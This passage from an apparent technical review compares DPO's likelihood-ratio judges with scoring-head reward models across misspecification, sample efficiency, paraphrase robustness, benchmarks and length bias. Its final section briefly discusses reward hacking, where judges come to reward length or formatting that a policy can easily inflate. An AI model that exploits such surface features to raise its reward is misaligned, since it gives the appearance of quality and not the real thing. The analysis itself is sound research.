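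where the gradients cover every parameter and come from the model before training. If some update can rank all the training pairs correctly, the direction of the update converges to the max-margin separator for these features. The scoring head in Theorem 2 reaches the same kind of solution, using differences between hidden representations instead of differences between gradients.

In this setting, a training step on one pair changes the score gap for another in proportion to the inner product of their features. The inner product can be nonzero even when the second pair uses new words, so whether a likelihood-ratio judge generalizes to paraphrases depends on how similar the gradients of the two wordings are.

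Sasaki and Sato also explain that if the chosen and rejected responses open with the same tokens, the gradients from those tokens are identical and cancel, so the update comes from the first differing token onward. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in Φ were close to zero. They wanted to explain why separately trained DPO models can be easy to merge, so they didn't test paraphrases or compare DPO with scoring heads.

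Other recent theory keeps some of these simplifications. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes DPO with fixed features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) lets a reward model learn its own features, but its inputs are random vectors instead of text, so the analysis does not cover synonyms. A theory of the gap between the two kinds of reward would need to let both learn their representations from the same text and predict how much a gradient step on a response changes each one's reward for a paraphrase.

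## What it costs to make the reward a probability distribution

Several papers argue that DPO's reward is harder to learn than a scoring head's because it has to be computed from a language model's probabilities. Their arguments concern model capacity, the amount of training data and the difficulty of writing good answers. None of their results is about lexical cues. If the papers are right, a likelihood-ratio judge could be less accurate than a scoring head without relying any more on particular words.

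### When the model can't express the true reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, studied what DPO learns from unlimited, clean data. They assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. They proved that DPO then picks, from all the rewards r that the model can express, the one that minimizes

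Σ n(y, y′) · KL( P_true(y beats y′) ‖ P_r(y beats y′) )

The sum covers every pair of responses to every prompt, and n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′ in the dataset. The KL divergence measures how far the judge's predicted win rate is from the true one.

If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero, so how often each comparison appears doesn't matter. Otherwise, the model is misspecified, and training trades off errors across comparisons, giving the most common ones the most weight. This resembles Liang and Jordan's example of misspecification, in which the predicted labels depended on how common each input was.

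Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability one third. If we shift the scores so that C gets zero, A scores βθ and B scores −βθ. Training can raise A above C only by pushing B below C by the same amount, so no value of θ ranks the responses correctly as B, A, C.

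Suppose the dataset compares only A with C. People choose A 73% of the time, and training matches this rate by setting βθ to 1. A then scores 1 and B scores −1, so the judge ranks B, the best response, last. The table shows what happens with other mixtures of comparisons when β = 1.

| Comparisons in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Average true reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
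| None (reference model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Only A with C | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.85 |
| 90% A with C, 5% for each other pair | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 1.87 |
| One third for each pair | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | 2.17 |
| Only A with B | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.20 |

When the other two pairs are equally common, A overtakes B once comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data. The policy then earns a lower reward than it did before training. Even in the last two rows, where B comes first, the judge wrongly ranks A below C.

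More data wouldn't help, because the table already assumes unlimited data. The reference model isn't the cause either. Yuda Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs a reference model that gives every response a reasonable probability, and this one gives each response a probability of one third.

But a scoring head with one weight and the same single feature (+1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C) would make the same mistake, so the failure isn't specific to probabilities. A real scoring head avoids it only if its representations carry enough information to express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues assume this condition holds, because they compare DPO with a two-stage method that has already learned the reward accurately.

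### Adding offsets to the scores

A policy with few parameters can't respond to every difference in reward. In the example, θ only trades A against B, so near the reference model, raising the rewards of A and B by the same amount doesn't change the best θ. Gopalan and colleagues use this fact in their remedy, AuxDPO. It adds a trainable offset δ to the score of each training response, so the loss depends on

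r(x, y⁺) + δ(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − δ(x, y⁻)

Unrestricted offsets could fit the data on their own, and the policy would then learn nothing. A penalty therefore pushes the average of δ(x, y) ∇ ln π_ref(y|x) toward zero. Offsets for which this average is zero don't change which policy is best, at least for policies close to the reference.

The gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires A and B to have equal offsets. With offsets of 1.5 for A and B and βθ = −0.5, the total scores are 1, 2 and 0. These scores match all the true differences, so the result no longer depends on how often the dataset compares each pair, and the policy now correctly favors B.

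AuxDPO helps the policy more clearly than it helps the judge. Its offsets apply only to the training responses, so a new response gets only its likelihood-ratio score. In the example, that score is still −0.5 for A and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks C above A.

Gopalan and colleagues nevertheless found large gains in ranking. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on RewardBench 2. The table shows the percentage change from each model's accuracy before training.

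| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | −8.2% | +18.4% |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in the other nine comparisons. These either used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, or trained and tested on parts of the same dataset. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, it got 25.4% right before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

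Gopalan and colleagues also tested training only some of each model's parameters, and AuxDPO's advantage was particularly clear when they trained just the last block or a small adapter within it. This fits their explanation, since a model with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards. The offsets might also help in other ways, such as absorbing the effect of mislabeled pairs. The experiments didn't include a scoring-head judge, so they don't show how much of the gap between the two kinds of judge comes from misspecification.

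The theory behind AuxDPO also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy so close to the reference model that its log-probabilities are nearly linear in the parameters. The usual β values of 0.1 or 0.01 let the policy change much more. The reversal in the three-response example doesn't depend on this assumption, because the score differences there are exactly proportional to θ.

### A simple reward can need a complicated policy

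Even if a policy can express the true reward, it may need more data to learn it. Shi and colleagues explain this by looking at the best policy one token at a time:

π_opt(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) · exp( q / β )

For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token, q is β ln E[ exp(q_next / β) ], where the average is over the tokens the reference model might write next. An early token's value therefore depends on what usually follows it, even if the token itself makes no difference to quality.

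Suppose again that people prefer "yes" to "no" by one point and don't care about the opening word. With β = 1, the best policy needs these values for four possible openings:

| Opening | Chance that the reference model continues with "yes" | Effect of the opening on the reward | Value q of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 90% | 0 | 0.93 |
| Well | 60% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Perhaps | 30% | 0 | 0.42 |
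| Honestly | 10% | 0 | 0.16 |

The policy has to learn each of these numbers, which reflect the reference model's behavior as well as people's preferences. So a reward that depends on a few features (a sparse reward) can require a policy that depends on nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues call this the "curse of value function".

They proved a version of this for responses of two tokens. The reward depends on the first token through d features, of which only k matter. DPO and the reward learner are both given how the reward depends on the second token. Error here is the average squared difference between the true and learned score gaps on n training pairs. DPO's error is on the order of d/n, and no other way of fitting the policy can improve on that order. If the reward learner can use at most k features, its error is at most on the order of k log d / n.

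The difference is modest at realistic sizes. If d = 4,096 and 5% of features matter, k is about 205 and k ln d is about 1,700, so the ratio of d to k ln d is only 2.4, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate by Yao and colleagues that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter when a reward model's representations are frozen. Over that range, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.6. It would reach 1, eliminating the difference, if about 12% of features mattered.

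Other conditions limit the result further:

- The lower bound on DPO's error holds only once n is on the order of d², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million preference pairs.
- Finding the best set of k features means searching through a huge number of combinations. Shi and colleagues also analyze a practical method that penalizes large weights, but its guaranteed error is on the order of √(k log d / n). At 17 million pairs, that bound is about 40 times larger than d/n, so it doesn't establish an advantage over DPO.
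- Developers normally train a scoring head with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't limit the number of features. In this setting, a head trained that way would also have an error on the order of d/n.

Razin and colleagues object that the result needs a nonstandard reward model and an estimation method tailored to one true reward. This reward model has separate weights for each position in the response and adds up the contributions, whereas a standard scoring head applies one list of weights at the end. Shi and colleagues chose this form to match the policy and make the comparison fair. They say their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens, although they expect the same problem there.

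Their experiment avoids these restrictions by using an ordinary scoring head and full-length responses. They started from GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, and trained both judges on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. The scoring head outperformed DPO's reward on both kinds of label when data were scarce, which fits the claim that a scoring head needs fewer examples. But a judge that learned about each word separately would also need more examples, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

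### When the scoring head is the weaker model

A difference in capacity can also favor DPO. In the three-response example, suppose the policy can give A, B and C any probabilities, while the scoring head still has its single weight. DPO then learns the true reward, while the scoring head ranks B last if most comparisons are between A and C.

Shi and colleagues tested both directions on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward and trained with an online version of DPO, which collects labels on new responses during training. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its head and last block.

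With a weak policy and a perfect reward model, the two-stage method produced a better policy than DPO. With a weak reward model, DPO did better, whether or not the policy was also weak. The perfect reward model was the true reward, so the first result doesn't show how well a scoring head learns from preferences. The second case is closer to practice, because developers sometimes save money by using a reward model much smaller than the policy. A small scoring head could lose the advantage of a simpler target.

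### Is writing a good answer harder than recognizing one?

Many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argued that this generation-verification gap explains why the two-stage method tends to produce better policies than DPO. A scoring head only has to recognize good answers, but a likelihood-ratio judge is also the policy, so it has to learn to write them.

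They proved that if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and training is exact, the two-stage method and DPO end up with the same policy, regardless of the amount of data. But in practice the two-stage method did better, even when they trained both on the same summarization preferences, starting from the same Pythia model.

On held-out pairs, a scoring head was the most accurate judge, followed by a judge that adds up log-probabilities without a reference model, and then DPO's likelihood ratio. The order was the same when each judge picked the best of several summaries and GPT-4o assessed its choices.

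Swamy and colleagues also used the scoring head to train policies. They had the model write 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with the scoring head, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This method used no extra human labels, but the resulting policies had win rates about 10 to 12 points higher than those trained directly on the human preferences. The advantage stayed roughly constant as the preference dataset grew.

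Their explanation is that a scoring head can learn a simple rule for recognizing good summaries from relatively few examples. The second stage then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. In support, they found that a scoring-head judge much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

The hypothesis predicts that the advantage should vanish when writing a good answer is no harder than recognizing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

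- They asked for two-word summaries, so that the policy had almost nothing to plan. Further training with the scoring head then improved DPO's win rate by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A judge would have to know the human summary to compute this score, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Here the extra training gave no improvement.

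Both results match the prediction, but they compare policies, not the ranking accuracy of judges. The ROUGE-L result may also have another explanation, because ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so a judge that relies on them would be at less of a disadvantage than usual. Swamy and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so their experiments can't show whether that matters.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* applies the argument to the judges. It attributes DPO's weaker generalization to learning to generate responses instead of to discriminate between them, and adds that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. It proposes computing the score without the softmax, the step that turns the model's raw outputs into probabilities, so the score would no longer be a log-ratio of probabilities. With frozen representations, this would also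 remove the negative token coefficients that penalize synonyms, but training on a word would still not raise its synonyms' scores.

### Judging without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues dispute that the difficulty of generation explains the gap in ranking accuracy. Their Theorem 1 shows that a likelihood-ratio judge can recognize every correct response while its policy remains unable to generate one. The proof takes the formula for the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO and sets the reward to δ for correct responses and zero for incorrect ones. Every correct response then scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one, and the probability of generating a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β).

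If the reference model writes a correct response once in a million attempts, the construction gives these results with β = 0.1:

| Margin δ | Ranking accuracy | Growth factor e^(δ/β) | Chance of writing a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 100% | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 485 million | 99.8% |

The first row illustrates Razin and colleagues' point. The judge is perfect, but its policy would need thousands of attempts to find a correct answer. They also prove that if the reference model's chance of success falls faster than any inverse polynomial as the prompt gets longer, the same can be true of an accurate judge's policy.

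The last row shows a limit to the argument. If a likelihood-ratio judge scores correct responses at least δ above every incorrect one, it must multiply the odds of a correct response by at least e^(δ/β), so a large enough margin makes the judge a good generator. But accurate ranking requires only some positive margin, and a trained judge may separate correct responses from the kinds of incorrect response it has seen without separating them from all the others.

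The construction also limits the curse of the value function. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, an opening that the reference model completes correctly once in a million attempts has a value of about 0.00001. The judge can therefore almost ignore the early tokens and give or withhold the reward near the end, when it is clear whether the answer is correct.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. The researchers generated 1,000 networks for training and 200 for testing, each with 10 points and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Both responses in each pair listed the points in some order, but only the chosen response's order formed a Hamiltonian cycle.

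Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of judge from Pythia-1B, a language model of about a billion parameters, with three random seeds. Both ranked every training pair correctly. On the test networks, the likelihood-ratio judge had an accuracy of 0.993 and the scoring head 0.980. But when the likelihood-ratio judge's policy wrote one answer for each network, it produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on. Other learning rates, values of β and network sizes gave similar results.

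This is good evidence that a likelihood-ratio judge can learn to check answers that it can't write. But the checking may have been quite easy. Each network has, on average, only about 17 of the 45 possible connections. If Razin and colleagues drew the rejected orders at random, about six of the ten steps in each would use a missing connection, and a judge would need to detect only one.

The chosen and rejected responses also contain the same ten numbers, so a judge can't identify the chosen response by looking for a particular number. If likelihood-ratio judges usually do worse because of lexical cues, it is unsurprising that this one kept up with the scoring head. But the experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it never changes a response's wording while keeping its meaning.

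Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may still explain why DPO often produces worse policies than the two-stage method. A DPO policy has to generate good answers, and the policy in the Hamiltonian experiment failed at this even though it judged answers very accurately.

Theorem 1 also leaves open how much data a judge needs. It proves that an accurate likelihood-ratio judge can exist, but Swamy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues argue that one is harder to learn from a limited number of examples. The Hamiltonian experiment is evidence against that claim for one artificial task. In summarization, the difficulty of learning to generate could still partly explain why the scoring head was more accurate on held-out pairs. Comparing the judges' ranking accuracy on two-word summaries could test this, since Swamy and colleagues compared only policies there.

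## Accuracy when the wording or the subject changes

Researchers noticed that DPO models were weaker judges before anyone linked the problem to particular words. *RewardBench* (2024) compared many publicly available judges on pairs in which one response is better for a clear reason, such as a correct fact or a working program. FsfairX, a scoring head with 8 billion parameters, scored 83.6 out of 100, while Tulu 2 DPO, with 70 billion, scored 76.1. The gap was widest on a group of older preference datasets, where FsfairX ranked 74.9% of the pairs correctly and Tulu 2 DPO 52.8%.

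These judges had different base models and training data, so the gap could have many causes. Some scoring heads had trained on the older datasets that the benchmark used for testing. The Starling scoring heads hadn't, but one of them still scored 71.4% on those datasets. DPO judges did well on some trick questions. In one set, the wrong answer responds to a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO judge, ranked 84% of those pairs correctly, compared with 68% for the best judge overall and 31% for the larger Starling scoring head.

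### The first matched comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of judge on the same pairs, starting from the same three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They used three training sets: votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers; HH-RLHF, conversations with human preferences; and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the better answer. They tested each judge on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three language models.

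| Training data | Same dataset: scoring head / DPO | Five other datasets: scoring head / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% / 79.0% | 64.0% / 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% / 72.3% | 66.8% / 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% / 78.8% | 67.9% / 65.4% |

On familiar data, DPO and the scoring head were about equally accurate, with the scoring head ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the scoring head was more accurate in over 90% of runs, and DPO's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. The exceptions included a DPO judge that used the smallest model and was trained on Chatbot Arena. It was about a point more accurate than the scoring head on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset.

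A new dataset brings new subjects, new wording and often a different kind of labeler, so this comparison can't show which of these changes hurts DPO. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests with the 2-billion-parameter model. In one, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama 3 models write new responses. In the other, they trained the judges on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The scoring head did better than DPO in both. But responses from a different model differ in content as well as wording, so the first test doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

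### Changing only the words

The agree-or-disagree experiment does isolate it. Razin and colleagues trained both judges on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Both judges ranked every pair correctly when the responses kept their original wording, including on 40 new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the scoring head's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the likelihood-ratio judge's fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

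The new prompts made almost no difference, which fits Im and Li's finding that DPO can generalize to new prompts when the response words stay the same.

The likelihood-ratio judge's accuracy was 2%, far worse than guessing, probably in part because both correct paraphrases open with "My". The test used only two paraphrases of agreement and two of disagreement. It shows that a likelihood-ratio judge can fail almost completely on a paraphrase, but it's poor evidence of how often that happens.

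### Six models trained on chat or mathematics

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of judges on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Each test set had 200 pairs. The table shows average accuracy over the six models and three random seeds.

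| Test set | Trained on chat: scoring head / likelihood ratio | Trained on mathematics: scoring head / likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% / 64.6% | 48.7% / 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% / 57.9% | 46.7% / 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% / 61.6% | 48.4% / 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% / 61.2% | 48.5% / 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% / 59.3% | 97.1% / 97.2% |
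| *RewardBench* mathematics | 51.3% / 73.7% | 98.8% / 51.5% |
| *RewardBench* code | 75.4% / 83.0% | 60.4% / 74.0% |

For the judges trained on chat, the scoring head averaged 66.5% accuracy on the three reworded test sets, and the likelihood ratio averaged 60.2%. On the three test sets about mathematics and code, the likelihood ratio did better, averaging 72.0% to the scoring head's 62.1%. The results were quite consistent across models. Each test set had 18 comparisons, and the scoring head won all of them on both the original chat answers and the paraphrases.

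Razin and colleagues conclude that likelihood-ratio judges are less robust to changes of wording. These judges are less accurate than scoring heads on reworded answers, but they were already 10.6 points behind on the original answers. Paraphrasing lowered the scoring head's accuracy by 6.5 points and the likelihood ratio's by 6.7. Translation into French lowered the scoring head's accuracy by 10.7 points and the likelihood ratio's by only 3.0. If dependence on particular words were the main difference between the judges, the gap would probably have widened when the words changed, but it barely changed for paraphrases and shrank for translations.

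They answer that the original test set already changes the wording. Its answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words, so a judge that depends on words would do badly there too. That's plausible, especially with only 2,000 training pairs. It also makes the chat results harder to interpret, because a judge that needs more data to learn the same thing would show the same gap on the original answers. Shi et al. and Swamy et al. offer explanations of that kind.

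The amount of training data seems to matter. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, and their DPO judges were only 1.7 points behind on new pairs from the same dataset. More data would help under either explanation, since a larger training set covers more wordings. The two studies also used different language models and training settings, so data may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

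### The large gap in mathematics

The largest gap was between the judges trained on RewardMATH. The scoring head and the likelihood ratio were equally accurate on RewardMATH itself, but on the mathematics pairs from *RewardBench*, the scoring head got 98.8% and the likelihood ratio got 51.5%.

Razin and colleagues count this test set as a change of wording, although its solutions aren't paraphrases. According to *RewardBench*, the correct solution in each pair is a reference answer and the incorrect one is a language model's attempt. A judge could therefore rank the pairs by recognizing how reference answers are written, without checking any mathematics. The scoring head was slightly more accurate here than on held-out problems from its own training set, which suggests that it had found something easy to recognize. If that was a style of writing, the scoring head was also relying on a surface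 feature, though one that didn't depend on particular words. Rewriting both solutions in the same style would test this.

The judges trained on mathematics were close to chance on chat answers, whatever the wording. They did better on code, where the likelihood ratio beat the scoring head by 13.6 points.

### How far the chat results reach

The UltraFeedback answers come from several language models of varying quality, so having GPT-4.1 rewrite them all probably made them more alike. The rewriting may have removed clumsy phrasing that helped identify the worse answer. Part of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from the pairs becoming harder to tell apart, even for a judge that doesn't depend on particular words. Testing on paraphrases written by people would help check this.

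The test sets were also small. With 200 pairs, chance moves a single judge's accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, and the paper's error margins reflect only variation between random seeds. Both judges scored the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise. The 11-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the 3-point gap in French is less certain.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. Razin and colleagues measured this distance and divided it by the spread of each judge's scores to put the judges on the same scale. The distance was larger for the scoring head on every test set, including the original chat answers, where it was 1.01 for the scoring head and 0.81 for the likelihood ratio. They cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning is slow when a judge gives different responses nearly the same score. A judge can therefore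 be less useful for training even when it ranks just as accurately.

### Two explanations that the ablations make unlikely

Two other differences between the judges might explain the gap: the likelihood ratio's use of intermediate positions and its reference model. A representation from the middle of a response may be misleading because the model hasn't seen the rest. Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities by training two more judges on the UltraFeedback pairs:

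- a scoring head that uses the average of the hidden representations at all positions in the response
- a likelihood judge with no reference model, whose score is simply ln π(y|x)

Neither change removed the pattern. Both scoring heads were more accurate than both likelihood judges on reworded answers, while the likelihood judges were at least as accurate on new subjects. So neither the use of intermediate positions nor the reference model seems to cause the gap.

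They ran these ablations with only one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one training set. They also point out that intermediate positions could still matter when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response. And in all of the ablations, the score still comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, which is the cause of the problem according to their theory. An experiment that changed only this feature would be stronger evidence. It could use the score without a softmax that *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes.

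### Why DPO can win on a new subject

Likelihood-ratio judges beat scoring heads on code after training on either chat or mathematics, so they aren't simply worse. Their greater dependence on words would explain why the scoring head loses its advantage when the subject changes, since its representations of good chat answers may not help it judge code, but not why the likelihood ratio pulls ahead. Razin and colleagues say that other factors must be involved and leave them to future work.

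The code pairs offer one clue, because *RewardBench* reports that the correct and incorrect programs often differ by only one or two tokens. When two responses share nearly all their words, there are few differences in wording to mislead a judge that depends on words. The likelihood ratio also scores the changed token directly, while a scoring head has to detect the change in a single vector that represents the whole program. This explanation would fit the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, where both responses contained the same ten numbers and the likelihood ratio was slightly more accurate. It's a guess, because nobody seems to have varied the amount of shared wording and measured the effect on both judges.

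The advantage in mathematics is less convincing. After training on chat, the likelihood ratio led by 22 points on the *RewardBench* pairs, but the two judges were level on RewardMATH. *RewardBench* is the set whose correct and incorrect solutions come from different sources, so the lead there may again depend on which writing style each judge scored higher.

The reversal also isn't consistent between studies. Lin and colleagues tested their 2-billion-parameter judges on the reasoning section of *RewardBench*, which combines the same mathematics and code pairs. The table compares their results with the average of Razin and colleagues' mathematics and code results.

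| Study | Training data | Scoring head | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |

With UltraFeedback as training data, the likelihood ratio beat the scoring head by 15 points in one study and trailed it by 11 in the other. Yong Lin worked on both, so a difference between research groups probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The later study used far fewer training pairs and different language models, and tested on a sample of the shorter examples. Scoring heads may need more chat data to be useful for judging code and mathematics. The choice of data also matters, since HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena gave opposite results within a single study.

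### A matched comparison that DPO won

*RM-Bench* (2024) contains the clearest result against the view that DPO judges are worse. It tests whether a judge detects errors in otherwise good answers. For chat, its developers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled several GPT-4o answers to the same question and picked a correct one and an incorrect one. They then varied the length and formatting of every answer and compared the versions in all combinations.

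They tested scoring heads and DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 series, trained on the same four preference datasets. The reference model has 13 billion parameters, more than any model in the two earlier matched studies.

| Training data | Scoring head | DPO with reference model | DPO without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
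| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

DPO did better with all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. Lin and colleagues found an advantage of roughly the same size for scoring heads, using two of the same training datasets. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and other training settings may have differed even though the preference data matched. Still, a general weakness in DPO's scoring rule should have shown up here.

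The type of test may explain the difference. In most of *RM-Bench*, the right and wrong answers come from the same model and share much of their content, so particular words should be less useful for telling them apart. In ordinary preference datasets, the two answers often come from different models. The published comparison gives only overall averages, so it doesn't show whether DPO did best on the most similar pairs.

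The DPO models in the last column were trained with a reference model but scored without it. Their scores therefore included how probable each response had been before training, which the loss had never trained them to correct for. This result is consistent with the ablation, where removing the reference model made little difference, because Razin and colleagues left it out of training as well. If a reference model was used in training, it should be kept for scoring.

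DPO variants also differ in how well they judge answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several on UltraFeedback and on two datasets the models hadn't trained on. DPOP and DPO with an added loss for imitating example answers lost more accuracy than the other variants. So a comparison between one DPO model and one scoring head may partly reflect the choice of variant.

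### Newer benchmarks of released judges

No other group seems to have repeated the paraphrase experiment with matched judges. The newer benchmarks cover more judges but mostly test them as their developers released them.

*RMGAP* comes closest to a matched comparison, because it includes a scoring head and a DPO model from the Tulu 3 project with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles, with prompts that each make one style the right choice. For example, a request for a legal definition calls for a short, formal answer, while a request for a talk for teenagers calls for a casual one. The scoring head ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model ranked 55.4% correctly. The scoring head picked the best of four responses 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

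That gap is larger than the average one in the study by Lin and colleagues, but it's hard to connect to surface features. In this benchmark, the style of a response determines whether it's the right one, so a judge has to use style to choose correctly. *RMGAP* paraphrases the prompts, while the theory about synonyms losing reward concerns the words of the response. The two judges also may not have been trained on the same preference pairs, even though they share a backbone.

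Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 judges on pairs from *RM-Bench* before and after changing the responses by replacing key words with synonyms, translating the text, or altering it in other ways. They measured each judge's confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the correct response, so they could detect a drop in confidence even if the judge's ranking stayed the same. To check whether a drop was due to chance, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the changes in confidence at random and counted how often this produced a drop as large as the real one.

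On chat questions, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 17 of the 21 scoring heads, and translation lowered the confidence of 18. Zang and colleagues suggest that these models may rely more on matching words than on understanding meaning. Others have made the same complaint about DPO. But *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a language model rewrite all its responses with different vocabulary and sentence structure, and found that the preferences of reward models persisted.

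The 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 DPO lost no significant confidence under any of the audit's ten changes. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, apparently the only other DPO judge in the audit, lost confidence under synonyms and translation, and lost even more when responses were made longer or formatting was added. Such different results from two models are weak evidence about DPO in general, and the audit didn't match any of the judges on training data.

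Model size may matter more than the audit's comparison of judge types suggests. The only three scoring heads that kept their confidence under both synonym substitution and translation were the three largest, with 27 to 34 billion parameters. Larger models may represent meaning more independently of wording, which would help a scoring head directly. It is unknown whether this would help a likelihood-ratio judge as much, because the matched paraphrase experiments stop at 8 billion parameters.

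## Length, style and reward hacking in both kinds of judge

Length and formatting are also surface features, and a model can easily learn to change them during training. Either kind of judge can come to reward them, though through different mechanisms.

### How length enters a likelihood ratio

A likelihood-ratio score is a sum over tokens, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so a small change that affects every token adds up.

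Suppose training lowers the probability of stopping from 2% to 1% at each position. Every other token then becomes about 1% more probable, which adds 0.01 to its log-ratio. With β = 0.1, these additions give a 300-token response 0.3 points and a 100-token response 0.1 points. The token that ends the response lowers both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The judge would give the longer response a 55% chance of winning even if the two were equally good. If each token gained 0.05 instead, the chance would be 73%.

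The effect can also favor short responses, depending on which model wrote them. If the trained model wrote the text, the expected log-ratio up to any position is a KL divergence, which can't shrink as the text continues, so extra tokens tend to raise the score. If the reference model wrote the text, the expected log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence, so extra tokens tend to lower the score.

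The reference model also removes a much larger effect of length. Without it, the score is β ln π(y|x), which falls with every token. If β is 0.1 and each token has a probability of about 0.5, a 300-token response scores −20.8 and a 100-token response scores −6.9. That gap would outweigh most differences in quality. This may partly explain why the DPO models in *RM-Bench* did worse without their reference models.

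### Two corrections for length

The simplest correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. SimPO, a variant of DPO that Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, trains on this average and uses no reference model. In the example above, both responses would gain the same 0.01 per token, so the longer one would lose its advantage.

Averaging creates a different problem, because padding can dilute a bad score. The response "My judgement: no" had a total log-ratio of −2.0 over four tokens, or −0.5 per token. If 16 more tokens follow and training did not change their probabilities, the total stays at −2.0 but the average rises to −0.1. Likewise, one decisive error lowers the average less in a long answer than in a short one.

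*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the sum and changes the goal instead. It subtracts a penalty of α for each token from the reward that the policy should maximize. Carried through the derivation of DPO, the penalty adds one term to the score gap inside the loss:

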